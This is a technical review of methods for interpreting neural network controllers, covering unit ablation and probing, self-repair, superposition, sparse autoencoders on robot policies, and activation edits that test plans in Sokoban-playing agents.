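Part of the answer may be that a Shapley value describes many damaged networks as well as the intact one. When units are restored in random order, on average half of the others are still missing when a given unit comes back. A unit may be valuable in those damaged networks but unnecessary in the intact one. Someone who wants to know what the working controller uses should therefore report ablation results for the candidate, its suspected duplicates, and all of them together, alongside any Shapley values.

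### Selective units and important units

A *selective* unit responds strongly to one event or category and weakly to others. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that, in networks that classify images, a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much its removal hurt performance. Networks that had memorised their training examples depended more on selective units than networks that generalised well did.

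This result concerns overall accuracy, which can hide a specific loss, as a game's total score can. If a network sorts images into 100 equally common categories and one unit is essential for a single category, removing that unit lowers overall accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, studied the same question in control tasks. They trained agents to balance a pole on a cart, to swing the pole up before balancing it, and to swing up a pendulum without a cart. Each agent's action network had a layer of 400 units followed by one of 300. The researchers held blocks of neighbouring units, covering 5% to 90% of a layer, at zero for a whole episode.

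Removing 120 of the 400 first-layer units never affected performance on the balancing task. In the two swing-up tasks, removing a block of that size usually hurt performance, but sometimes it had little effect, and in a few cases it improved the agent's score. Removing 30% of the second layer was almost always very harmful in the two tasks with a cart, but much less harmful in the pendulum task. These controllers evidently had spare capacity in some places and not in others.

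The smallest blocks contained 15 or 20 units, so the experiment doesn't show what any single unit contributes. Neighbours in such a layer have no special relationship, so zeroing a block might remove one copy of a signal and leave another. Zeroing so many units also removes their constant output, which may have caused some of the damage.

Meyes and colleagues also measured how closely each remaining unit's activity followed the agent's actions. In the swing-up task with a cart, these correlations were generally weak in the intact agent. Removing one block of 20 units made them much stronger, and the agent failed. Meyes and colleagues connect this to Morcos and colleagues' finding that good networks rely less on selective units.

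The failure may have come before the change in activity, though. The action network is not recurrent, so within a step, units in the first layer can't respond to the loss of their neighbours, except perhaps through layer-wide normalisation. Their activity changes mainly because the agent now receives different observations, such as a fallen pole. A more direct test would be to remove the units with the strongest correlations and compare the damage with that from removing equally active but less selective units.

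The counting agents show more clearly that a conspicuous property can matter little. In the agent that waited for 7 steps, Saggie-Wexler and colleagues switched off each neuron's ability to accumulate input. Accumulation changed firing most in two neurons, but there it contributed little to the agent's performance. It mattered most in the main counting neuron, where it affected only about 3% of steps.

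### Compensation after an ablation

A duplicate carries the signal all the time, but other units may carry it only after an ablation. For example, a controller might have a grasp latch, A, and a second unit, B, that switches on when 3e − 4A − 1 is above 0, where e is 1 while the robot holds an object. While the robot holds an object with A on, the sum is −2, so B stays off. With A ablated, the sum is 2, and B takes over. A probe on recordings of normal runs would not find the signal in B, and ablating B alone would change nothing. To find such a backup, researchers have to ablate A, record new episodes and search the remaining units again.

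Research on language models calls this kind of recovery *self-repair*. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when one attention layer, a stage that moves information between words, is ablated, a later layer can make up for some of the loss. This happened even though the models had not been trained with parts missing. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the effect in models of several families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot from one text to another.

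Rushing and Nanda traced part of the compensation after an ablation to normalisation, which does not require a backup unit. In a simplified version, a network divides its activations by their overall size. Activations of 3 and 4 have an overall size of 5, so they become 0.6 and 0.8. If an ablation sets the 3 to 0, the 4 becomes 1.0 instead of 0.8, so the remaining signal grows by a quarter.

This mechanism isn't specific to language, and the controllers that Meyes and colleagues tested also have normalised layers. Saggie-Wexler and colleagues also report that a 2004 study by Keinan applied the Shapley method to controllers evolved to tolerate faults and uncovered how the tolerance works. That is evidence of compensation in controllers under pressure to develop it, but ordinary training may produce less.

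Researchers can distinguish compensation inside the network from correction through closed-loop feedback by giving the intact and ablated controllers the same recorded observations. With identical inputs, any change in the other units must come from inside the network.

### Combining the two kinds of result

The table shows how probe and ablation results together bear on the four claims. It applies when the probe reads only the candidate unit, on new episodes and with the usual controls, and the ablation replaces the unit's value with one from its normal range. A signal is "localised" here if no other unit carries it equally well.

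| Probe on the unit | Loss after ablation | Present in the state | Localised | Used | Rightly named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Only in behaviour that depends on the event | Supported | Supported | Supported | Open |
| Good | None | Supported | Open | Open | Open |
| Good | In all behaviour | Supported | Open | Open | Open |
| Poor | Only in behaviour that depends on the event | Open | Weakened | Open | Weakened |
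| Poor | None | Open | Weakened | Weakened for this unit | Weakened |

If a probe predicts the event well from a unit but ablating that unit doesn't change behaviour, the next step is to ablate it together with every other unit that predicts the event, including any that begin to do so after the first ablation. If behaviour still doesn't change, the claim that the controller uses the signal becomes much weaker.

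If ablating a unit impairs all behaviour, the test needs a gentler intervention, such as changing the unit for only a few steps after the event. If ablation impairs only a specific behaviour but a probe decodes the signal poorly from the unit, mean ablation can show whether the unit supplies a constant, as unit b did. If mean ablation causes the same loss, the unit may carry part of a signal that a probe can decode only from several units together.

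## Events spread over shared units

A controller can represent one event in one unit, spread one event over many units, or use the same units for many events. Tests of single units work well only when each event has its own unit.

Suppose a grasp raises each of 100 units by 0.1, and unrelated activity makes each unit vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each unit alone marks the grasp with an AUC of only about 0.64. Multiplying every unit by 0.1 and adding the results gives a sum that rises by 1 at the grasp. If the units vary independently, the sum's unrelated variation still has a standard deviation of 0.2, so its AUC is above 0.999. Researchers call a weighted combination like this a *direction*. None of these units is enough by itself, whereas either of the two duplicate grasp latches was. Zeroing one unit removes only 1% of the signal, so ablating units one at a time would probably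 show no effect.

Suppose two events share two units. Event A sets the units to (0.71, 0.71) and event B sets them to (−0.71, 0.71). Both units respond to both events, so neither unit can be labeled with a single event. But the two directions are at right angles, so the reading along A's direction is 1 when A happens and 0 when B happens, and a researcher can remove A's direction without affecting B. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, that this kind of sharing disappears if one rotates the axes by 45 degrees. *Superposition* requires directions that overlap. Some overlap is unavoidable once a network stores more events than it has units, and removing one event's direction then disturbs others.

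A unit that responds to several events is only weak evidence of superposition. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes a mathematical result that random starting weights produce such units even when a network has more units than features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis that such units can't prove.

### Why a signal need not match a unit

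Training changes the weights to improve the controller's output, and many different internal arrangements can produce the same output. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple argument for this. If a layer's activations pass straight into the next set of weights, multiplying the activations by any invertible matrix M and those weights by its inverse leaves the network's output unchanged, but every unit now holds a different mixture of signals. Because the output is the same, training doesn't favor the version in which each unit holds a single signal. This applies to the *residual stream* of a transformer, the running list of activations that each layer reads and adds to. Vision-language-action models are usually built from transformers.

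The argument fails when the network applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately. Suppose two units hold (1, −1) and the network applies a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The result is (1, 0). If the network first rotates the pair by 45 degrees, the units hold (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The two versions give different results, so it can matter which signal lies along which unit. The tanh function in a simple recurrent network has a similar effect.

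Gates are another reason for signals to line up with units. An LSTM multiplies each stored value by its own gate, which sets how much of the value is kept. A controller that has to remember a grasp for 50 steps but forget a collision after two can do this easily if it stores the two events in separate units. If the events share units, a gate that erases one also erases part of the other.

A penalty on the sum of absolute activations also favors aligning signals with single units. A signal of length 1 adds 1 to the sum if it occupies a single unit, but 10 if it is spread evenly over 100 units at 0.1 each. None of these pressures guarantees alignment, and Elhage and colleagues found that features often didn't align with units even where there was an incentive. In the capture-the-flag agents, the flag signal moved into a single unit only late in training.

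### Why rare events are likely to share

Shi and colleagues illustrate the case for sharing with two events and one unit, where each event happens independently with probability p. If the network uses the unit for only one event, it makes an error whenever the other happens. If it instead sets the unit to 1 for the first event and −1 for the second, it fails only when both happen at once, because they cancel and the unit is 0.

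If each misread event counts as one error, the average number of errors is p for the dedicated unit and 2p² for the shared one. With p = 0.02, these are 0.02 and 0.0008, so sharing reduces errors by a factor of 25. With p = 0.5, sharing has no advantage.

A linear regression on the shared unit explains only half of each event's variance, however rare the events are, but a threshold on the unit detects almost every occurrence. A low score from a linear probe therefore doesn't show that the unit lacks information about an event.

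Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer units and then recover it. With five features of different importance and two units, what the network stored depended on how often each feature was zero. When the features were almost always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Storing more features improves the score, but overlapping features interfere with each other. This interference matters less when features rarely occur together.

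*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions than rare ones. But training won't necessarily give a rare event a clean direction just because people care about it. A robot's collision with a person might happen too rarely in training to affect the average reward much, so it could easily share units with other events.

For a progress marker, "rare" must mean that the signal is on for few steps. A momentary grasp detector may be on for 2% of steps, but a latch that switches on at the same grasp may stay on for half the episode. By the argument above, the detector is a much better candidate for sharing units. Markers for consecutive stages of a task may also be on together, in which case the independence assumption in the simple example fails. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) found that such correlations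 affect the geometry of the features. In one of its networks, the arrangement of features related to months matched the patterns in which they were active together.

Memory can increase the pressure to represent events in shared units. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Sharma and colleagues (2026) on recurrent networks that must repeat each input after a fixed delay, so the hidden state has to preserve both the input and its age. With three events and a delay of ten steps, it could have to distinguish about 30 combinations of event and age.

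This theory comes mostly from small networks with known features. Elhage and colleagues themselves say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

### Three events in two units

Suppose a controller has two units and three events, with these directions:

| Event | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If several events happen at once, their values add. To read an event, a later layer multiplies each of the state's two values by the matching value in the event's direction, adds the two products, and sets any negative result to zero.

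If only event 2 happens, the state is (−0.5, 0.87). Its reading for event 2 is 0.25 + 0.76, or about 1. The readings for events 1 and 3 are both −0.5, which become 0. Each event can be read perfectly when it happens alone. If events 1 and 2 happen together, the state is (0.5, 0.87) and their readings are only 0.5 each. If all three happen, they cancel to (0, 0), which is also the state when nothing has happened.

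A search for single units would give a misleadingly good result here. When the events occur one at a time, unit 1 has a value of 1 for event 1 and 0 or below otherwise, so it has an AUC of 1 as a marker for event 1. Setting unit 1 to zero erases event 1, but it also changes event 2's state to (0, 0.87), which lowers event 2's reading from 1 to about 0.75. Event 3's reading falls by the same amount. If the three events are equally common, unit 1's average is 0, so mean ablation has the same effect.

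Whether the side effect is visible in behaviour depends on the reading at which the rest of the controller acts. If it acts on any reading above 0.6, the ablation removes only the behaviour that depends on event 1, so it looks perfectly specific. If it acts only on readings above 0.8, the same ablation stops its response to all three events.

Even when event 2's direction is correct, removing everything along it also lowers event 1's reading, to 0.75. As *Spectral Superposition* (2026) states, changing one feature inevitably perturbs others that share its dimensions.

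The interference between any two events can be much smaller in a large network. For d directions of length 1 in m units, the largest overlap between two of them is at least

√((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

The limit is 0.5 for three events in two units and about 0.026 for 768 events in 512 units, although the ratio is the same. If the larger network came close to its limit, removing one event's direction would lower any other reading by less than 0.1%. If each event were spread evenly over all 512 units, zeroing one unit would lower every reading by about 0.2%. Ablating a single unit would then appear to do nothing, even though the unit carried part of every event.

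### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can search for such directions without labels by training a sparse autoencoder on recorded activations. It turns the hidden state h into a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild h from that list:

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = z_1 d_1 + … + z_n d_n + b_d

The W_e and the b's are learned weights and constants. Each entry z_i is a *feature*, and d_i is its direction in the hidden state. In the basic version, training minimises

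‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z_1 + … + z_n)

where the first part measures the reconstruction error and the second penalises activity. Training usually holds the directions at a fixed length, since otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by shrinking z and enlarging d. Some newer versions replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the largest entries.

In the example with two units, a dictionary of three features could recover the three event directions. Suppose events 1 and 2 often happen together. Rebuilding their joint state exactly from the original directions takes two features, each at 1, with a total penalty of 2λ. A fourth feature pointing along (0.5, 0.87) could rebuild it alone, with a penalty of λ. A larger dictionary may therefore contain a feature for "events 1 and 2", even though the controller has no separate signal for the combination. The features found depend partly on the dictionary's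 size and on which events coincide in the recordings.

Features can also split. A network's single signal for "object grasped" might become two features, one for bowls and one for cartons. Each would have high precision as a grasp marker but poor recall, and ablating one would leave the other intact. Shi and colleagues list splitting among several known faults that can be present despite a good score. They also cite Cui and colleagues (2025), whose analysis shows recovery of the true features only under strict conditions on sparsity. The survey also reports a comparison by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

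Reconstruction error is an especially poor test of whether an autoencoder represents rare events. If an event occurs in 2% of steps and moves the state by a distance of 1, it contributes about 0.02 to the total variance. If the total is 20, an autoencoder can fail to represent the event at all and still explain 99.9% of the variance.

### Robot events as a reference for features

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, used events in a robot's movement to choose which features to test. They studied two robot policies, OpenVLA and π0.5, on LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks. OpenVLA outputs each action as a series of discrete tokens. In π0.5, a backbone processes images and instructions, and an "action expert" generates continuous movements.

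They first tested the effect of replacing the original state with the rebuilt one. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the autoencoder explained 99.9% of the variance, yet the robot's success rate fell from 68.0% to zero. At layer 31 it fell to 34.8%. Jin and colleagues suggest that small errors push OpenVLA's action tokens into the wrong category, after which the robot often stalls and keeps receiving the same observation. In π0.5, success stayed above 95% at every layer they tested.

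The dictionaries were also fairly small for undoing superposition. Those for π0.5 had exactly as many features as the hidden state had dimensions. OpenVLA's had 32,768 features for 4,096 dimensions, but only about 2,600 features (8%) were ever active at layer 31. If these policies store more signals than they have dimensions, the dictionaries must have merged or missed some of those signals.

#### How the events were found and scored

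Jin and colleagues defined events without using the autoencoder. They found the smallest set of points on the gripper's path that, when joined by straight lines, closely approximated the path. This gave about four to seven key moments per attempt. They grouped the moments within each task by camera images, gripper position and status, and progress through the attempt. They kept groups that occurred in at least half of the attempts, which covered stages such as approach, grasp and release. The method can't find an event that leaves the gripper's path unchanged, such as an object slipping.

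To score a feature, they compared its activation from five steps before each event to five steps after it with three shapes: a pulse, a step up and a step down. They subtracted each shape's average, so constant activity scores zero. A latch, which goes from 0 to 1 at the event and stays there, has a best score of about 1.65 across the three shapes. A momentary detector, which is at 1 only on the event step, has a best score of about 0.51. The method can find both, but it favours latches over momentary detectors of the same height.

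The score is more useful for finding candidate features than for identifying what they represent. It doesn't measure how often a feature changes at times other than the event, so it gives little evidence of precision. The main ranking also averages over all events in a group of tasks, which favours features that respond to many events over those that mark only one.

#### What the interventions did

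For each selected feature, Jin and colleagues subtracted z_i d_i from the hidden state and didn't change the part that the autoencoder couldn't reconstruct. This alters the hidden state less than removing a whole direction. In the three-event example, when only event 1 happens, the reading for event 2 is zero, so removing "feature 2" changes nothing. When both events happen, the reading for event 2 is 0.5 instead of 1, so the method removes only part of event 2.

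The table shows average success rates when they removed one feature at a time for the whole attempt.

| Site | No change | Best match to events | Highest average activation | Random active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 73.0% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

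The OpenVLA result is the best evidence for the method. Features that changed at events mattered more than features that were very active, and the two groups hardly overlapped. Three features accounted for almost all the loss.

In the π0.5 backbone, removing single features had very little effect. Removing 16 random features at once from the first layer reduced success on one group of tasks from 97.8% to 8.0%, but the same test at layer 16 had almost no effect. A deep layer of the backbone can influence fewer layers of the action expert, so a null result there may be due to the layer's position as well as redundancy.

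Jin and colleagues found that removing almost any highly ranked feature made the action expert fail, which they interpret as broad sensitivity to interference. Partially suppressing the best autoencoder feature at layer 17 reduced success only slightly more than changes of the same size along other directions. Success fell from 99.0% to 77.0% when they suppressed the feature, to 79.5% for a high-variance direction, and to 83.0% for a single hidden unit. In OpenVLA, neither suppressing the feature nor making the matched changes had a clear effect, so that test couldn't show whether the feature's direction was special.

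#### Why the features are not isolated causes

Jin and colleagues say that their edits can't cleanly isolate causal variables, because a feature may represent a pattern of movement that many tasks share. For each of 30 events, they suppressed the highest-scoring feature in the event's original task and in a different task. In OpenVLA, success fell by 17.8 percentage points in the original task and 17.3 in the other. In the action expert, it fell by 24.0 and 26.9 points.

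This rules out features that matter only in one task, but the feature could still be a general grasp marker, which should matter wherever the robot grasps something. Suppressing the feature only just after a grasp would test for this. Jin and colleagues tried shorter suppressions in the action expert, but timed them relative to the end of the task. The success rate was 71.1% when they suppressed a feature for the last 30 steps, 58.3% for an earlier 30-step period in which it was very active, and 16.7% for the whole attempt.

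Success rates also didn't reflect changes in movement. At layer 5 of the action expert, amplifying one feature by half raised a bowl's maximum height by 6.1 centimetres, and amplifying another in a different task raised it by 7.2 centimetres, but every attempt still succeeded. One of these features came from the random sample, so a feature didn't need to match events well to affect lifting. In a later experiment, amplifying a different feature didn't increase lifting when the robot had an unrelated instruction. That feature could adjust a lift already under way, but there was no evidence that it could start one.

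The features also depended on the autoencoder's random starting weights. At most two of the top five features matched between any two autoencoders trained with different seeds. The damage from removing the top features was much more stable, with average success at layer 17 falling by 67.0 to 88.7 percentage points across three autoencoders. These results support the claim that the method finds influential directions, but they give little reason to treat "feature 980" as a part of the robot policy with a fixed meaning.

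### Training a sparser controller

Researchers can also try to make the controller easier to read. Simmons-Edler and colleagues did this with their foraging agents by removing the 90% of weights with the smallest magnitudes during training. The pruned agents performed similarly to unpruned ones, and the decoder for past and future positions was moderately more accurate. The units that contributed to decoding past and future positions also separated more clearly for positions further away in time.

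Pruning might encourage this separation because rotating the axes of a network with few connections generally produces one with many, so a pruned network can't mix its units freely. But the decoder read all 512 units, and better accuracy from the whole state doesn't show that any one unit is easier to interpret. The study also decoded position rather than events such as meals.

Pruning mattered less for decoding than an extra training objective that rewarded the agents for predicting their own position. Without this objective, decoding fell to chance, and performance worsened in large arenas but not in small ones. The clear position signal therefore came partly from the researchers' choice of training objective.

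Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) studied single units in robot controllers in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*. They measured how much more information the best unit carried about a behaviour than the next-best unit did. A score of 0 means that the two units are equally informative, and 1 means that one unit carries all the information and the others carry none. In locomotion tasks, neural circuit policies, a compact design with sparse wiring, scored 0.22, compared with 0.18 for ordinary fully connected networks and 0.15 for LSTMs. In one simulated runner, one unit followed the phases of the gait and another peaked when the runner was about to lose its balance.

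Even the best score is far from one unit per behaviour. Wang and colleagues derived the list of behaviours from decision trees fitted to each network's own units, so different designs were scored against different lists. The designs also differed in more than wiring. The result is encouraging for sparse controllers, but it doesn't show that sparsity caused the improvement.

Whether a sparser controller helps depends on which controller the researcher wants to understand. If the sparse version will run on the robot, a marker in it is useful as long as the robot still works well. A sparse copy trained to explain an existing controller is a different network, and may use different internal signals even if it earns similar rewards. For example, agents with and without a memory can solve the same timing task. An autoencoder leaves the original controller unchanged but adds its own errors to the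 explanation.

Pushing a network not to share units between events can also remove the signal a researcher hopes to find. *Understanding AI from the Inside* argues that superposition isn't inevitable, because it depends on architectures that allow it. But when Elhage and colleagues' networks didn't use superposition, they often dropped the less important features. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that pruning hurt a 128-unit agent but did little harm to the 512-unit version. A small controller whose units each respond to only one event might therefore represent common events but not a rare collision.

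A sparse copy can still suggest what to look for in the original controller. If the copy has a clear grasp latch, researchers can search the original for a direction that switches on and off at the same moments, then test it there.

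## Overwriting a signal to test whether it is used

Clamping the forager's neuron made the forager graze where it would normally have explored, which is a more specific effect than general harm. Overwriting a signal with a false value also tests for a specific effect. Suppose a robot sorts objects into five bins by colour, and has to remember the colour because its gripper hides the object. If researchers remove the signal that seems to hold the colour, the robot may put red objects in the wrong bins, but many other faults would have the same effect. If they replace "red" with "blue" and the robot uses the signal, it should take red objects to the blue bin. A fault that made it choose a bin at random would send them there only 20% of the time.

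Overwriting a signal with a false value tests what the signal represents as well as whether the controller uses it. If the edit doesn't change the controller's behaviour, the result is harder to interpret, because a second copy of the signal may still hold the true colour.

### Changing one component

If the signal occupies a single unit, overwriting it just means replacing that unit's value. If it lies along a direction, researchers have to change the component along that direction and leave the rest of the state alone. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the standard formula. Let v be a direction of length 1, h_B the state in the current run, and h_A the state in a donor run where the signal has the value the researchers want. The readings along v are

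p_A = v · h_A and p_B = v · h_B

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The edited state is

h_B′ = h_B + (p_A − p_B)v

For example, let v be (0.6, 0.8) and h_B be (1, 2), so that p_B is 2.2. If the donor's reading p_A is 0.2, the edit adds −2v to h_B, changing it to (−0.2, 0.4). The reading along v is now 0.2, and the reading at right angles to v, along (−0.8, 0.6), remains 0.4.

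### Controls for an edit

A large enough change in any direction can alter behaviour, so researchers compare the edit with changes of the same length along random directions. If the real edit has a larger effect than all of 50 random ones, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 51, or about 2%. This test is fairly easy to pass because, in a state with 256 units, a random direction typically has an overlap of only about 1/16 with any given direction, so it may barely change anything the controller uses. A stricter test uses directions along which the state varies a lot, or that carry some other readable property.

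As with resample ablation, the new value should come from a real state, matched for step and action. Researchers can also swap in a value from a donor whose signal matches that of the current run. This should change nothing, so any effect measures the disturbance caused by the swap itself.

Researchers should write down the behaviour they predict, and when it should appear, before running the test. They should also choose the layer and strength of the edit using episodes that are not used in the test, to avoid selection bias.

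### Success through an unused pathway

Even an edit that produces the predicted behaviour can mislead. Suppose a state has two units. Unit 1 is 0 before a grasp and 1 after it, but nothing later in the network uses it. Unit 2 is always 0 in normal runs, but the robot would head for the bin if Unit 2 rose above 0.3. Neither unit contributes to the robot's normal response to a grasp.

The direction v = (0.71, 0.71) lies halfway between the two units. The state after a grasp is (1, 0), with a reading of 0.71, and the state before it is (0, 0), with a reading of 0. Copying the post-grasp reading into the pre-grasp state gives (0.5, 0.5). Unit 2 is now above 0.3, so the robot heads for the bin as if it had grasped something. The copied reading came from unit 1, but the edit changed the robot's behavior through unit 2, a combination that never occurs in normal operation.

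Makelov and colleagues call this an *interpretability illusion*, and found it in language models. In one task, a model must identify which of two people in a sentence receives something. They trained a direction to change the model's answer, and found one that did so in a layer that earlier work had judged to contribute almost nothing to the task. The direction seemed to encode a name's position. They also found a direction elsewhere in the model that passed further tests of its role, so they do not reject this kind of edit in general.

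One check is to copy the whole state instead of one component. In the two-unit example, this turns (0, 0) into (1, 0), and the robot doesn't respond. If copying one component has an effect but copying the whole state doesn't, the one-component edit has probably activated a dormant pathway. Researchers can also split the direction into the part that affects later layers and the part that doesn't, and test the first part alone. In the example, that part is unit 2, which has the same value in both states, so copying it changes nothing.

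The same numbers also fit a description in which the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) both carry the grasp signal, and the edit changes one without the other. Both directions have a reading of 0.71 after a grasp, and their effects on unit 2 cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but find it implausible that so many layers would contain pairs of signals that cancel.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Whichever side is right, the two-unit example shows that a successful edit alone doesn't establish how the network normally produces the behaviour. The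 risk of misreading an edit is greatest when researchers train the direction to change behaviour, since training then rewards any pathway that works.

### Reading a plan in Sokoban

The most thorough overwriting experiments on a recurrent controller come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The networks follow a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, with three recurrent layers that run three times before each move. Each layer's hidden state is laid out like the board, with 32 channels that each hold one value per square.

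Networks of this kind behave as if they plan. In one test, the network's success rate rose by 4.7% when it was given six extra steps to process the first observation before moving.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the agent's plan by training linear probes to predict two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each fact has five possible answers (up, down, left, right and never). Each probe took as input only the 32 values for its own square in one layer, so it had just 160 weights.

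These probes did far better than probes trained on the observation. When drawn on the board, their predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The predictions also became more accurate during extra thinking steps, even though the board didn't change.

### Edits that changed the plan

To test whether the agent uses this plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long route. At every step, they added the probe's "never" vector to the state at squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent had moved or pushed the box that way. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

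The experiment used 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. A comparison run repeated the edits with vectors from five untrained probes, scaled to similar lengths.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
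| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained vectors did much better on average, but the random ones varied widely. For the agent's route in layer 3, the five random probes had an average success rate of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points, so at least one of them must have succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels. This is probably because each level has only two routes, so almost any disturbance along the short one can push the agent onto the other. The box edits in layer 3 are better evidence, because none of the random probes did well there.

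Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested similar probes on standard hard levels instead of specially built ones. Bush and colleagues had added a whole vector whatever the state already contained. Taufeeque and colleagues made the smallest change that would raise the probe's reading to a chosen value α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²

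Here p is the probe's list of weights and ‖p‖² is the sum of their squares. If the reading is already above α, the state doesn't change. They also set the readings for the competing directions to zero. For each probe, they searched for the α that worked best.

The table gives each probe's F1 score and two measures of how often an edit changed the agent's action as intended. The "average" column counts every attempt. The "best case" column counts a position as a success if any of three alternative directions worked.

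| What the probe reads | F1 | Average | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next push from a square | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's next move from a square | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The second and third probes decoded their signals reasonably well, but editing those signals rarely had the intended effect. Only edits made with the box probe strongly influenced the agent's actions.

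Taufeeque and colleagues say that many box edits failed because they would have pushed a box into a dead end, which the network resisted. They introduced the best-case measure to allow for this. But at least one of three attempts will succeed more often than a single attempt, whatever causes the failures. If each attempt had an independent 49.3% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 87% of the time, slightly more than the measured 82.5%. The same calculation gives 20%, 16% and 13% for the other probes, almost exactly the measured values. The best-case scores therefore don't support the dead-end explanation, though it may well be right.

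### Path channels

A probe combines many channels, and some of them may only correlate with the plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the same network one by one and found that many hold the plan directly. For example, a high value in a "box right" channel at a square means the network will push a box right from there. They call the 59 channels that hold parts of future routes *path channels*.

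They first tested these labels by ablation. At each step, they erased what a group of channels had carried over from earlier steps, and the network then recomputed those channels from the observation and the other channels. Ablating the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while ablating the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Since ablating a larger group might do more damage just because of its size, they also ablated 37 path channels chosen at random, which lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

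They then overwrote the channels to make the agent take a different action, and counted a success if any alternative worked.

| Signal overwritten | Success |
|---|---|
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box-movement probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Agent-movement probe | 20.7% |
| Next-action channels just before the output | 99.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude from results like these that the probes found a "predictive, not causal representation". The agent-movement results support this well, but the box-movement results barely do, because the margins of error for 86.3% and 82.5% overlap. The probe scores are also identical to those from 2024, which came from hard levels, whereas the later study used medium-difficulty levels by default. The 99.7% result is little evidence about planning, because overwriting the last signal before the output is close to choosing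 the action directly.

More importantly, they traced how the weights build the plan. Each channel's value at a square depends on the values at neighbouring squares, through small grids of weights called *kernels*. Some kernels extend a path forward from a box, so a planned push to the right raises the "box right" channel one square further on. Others extend a path backward from a target. Kernels that continue in a straight line are stronger than those that turn, so the network tends to plan a turn only when it can't go straight.

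At a wall, the channels take negative values. The same kernels carry these values back along the path and erase it, which lets another route develop. When Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues removed the negative values, the agent ignored a wall, according to their slides on this work, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*. If two routes compete at the same square, connections between the channels let the stronger direction suppress the weaker one. When the researchers cut the connections between "box down" and "box right" in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

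The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and its plans became unstable over longer distances. From their understanding of the kernels, the researchers also predicted that strengthening the path-extending weights would help. Multiplying those weights by 1.4 allowed the network to solve a 40-by-40 level.

This evidence resolves much of the worry about dormant pathways. During normal play, the weights build the plan in the path channels, and other channels extract the next move and pass it to the output. The overwritten signal is therefore part of a pathway that the network normally uses. The account is incomplete because 21 channels have no clear label, but Taufeeque and colleagues also found the main components in four other trained networks.

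### How a plan differs from a record

A path channel represents pushes that the agent has yet to make, whereas a latch records something that has already happened. Sokoban shows the whole board at every step, so a network that loses its plan can work it out again. In the 2024 experiments, when the researchers stopped enforcing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. A controller can't reconstruct a record of an event that left no visible trace, and a latch with a false value would normally keep it until the next reset.

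The two signals also differ in what makes them correct. If an edit makes the agent plan a longer route and then take it, the new plan was an accurate prediction. But a grasp latch set while the gripper is empty is wrong whatever the robot does next. We therefore can't infer from successful edits to a plan how a controller would respond to a false memory.

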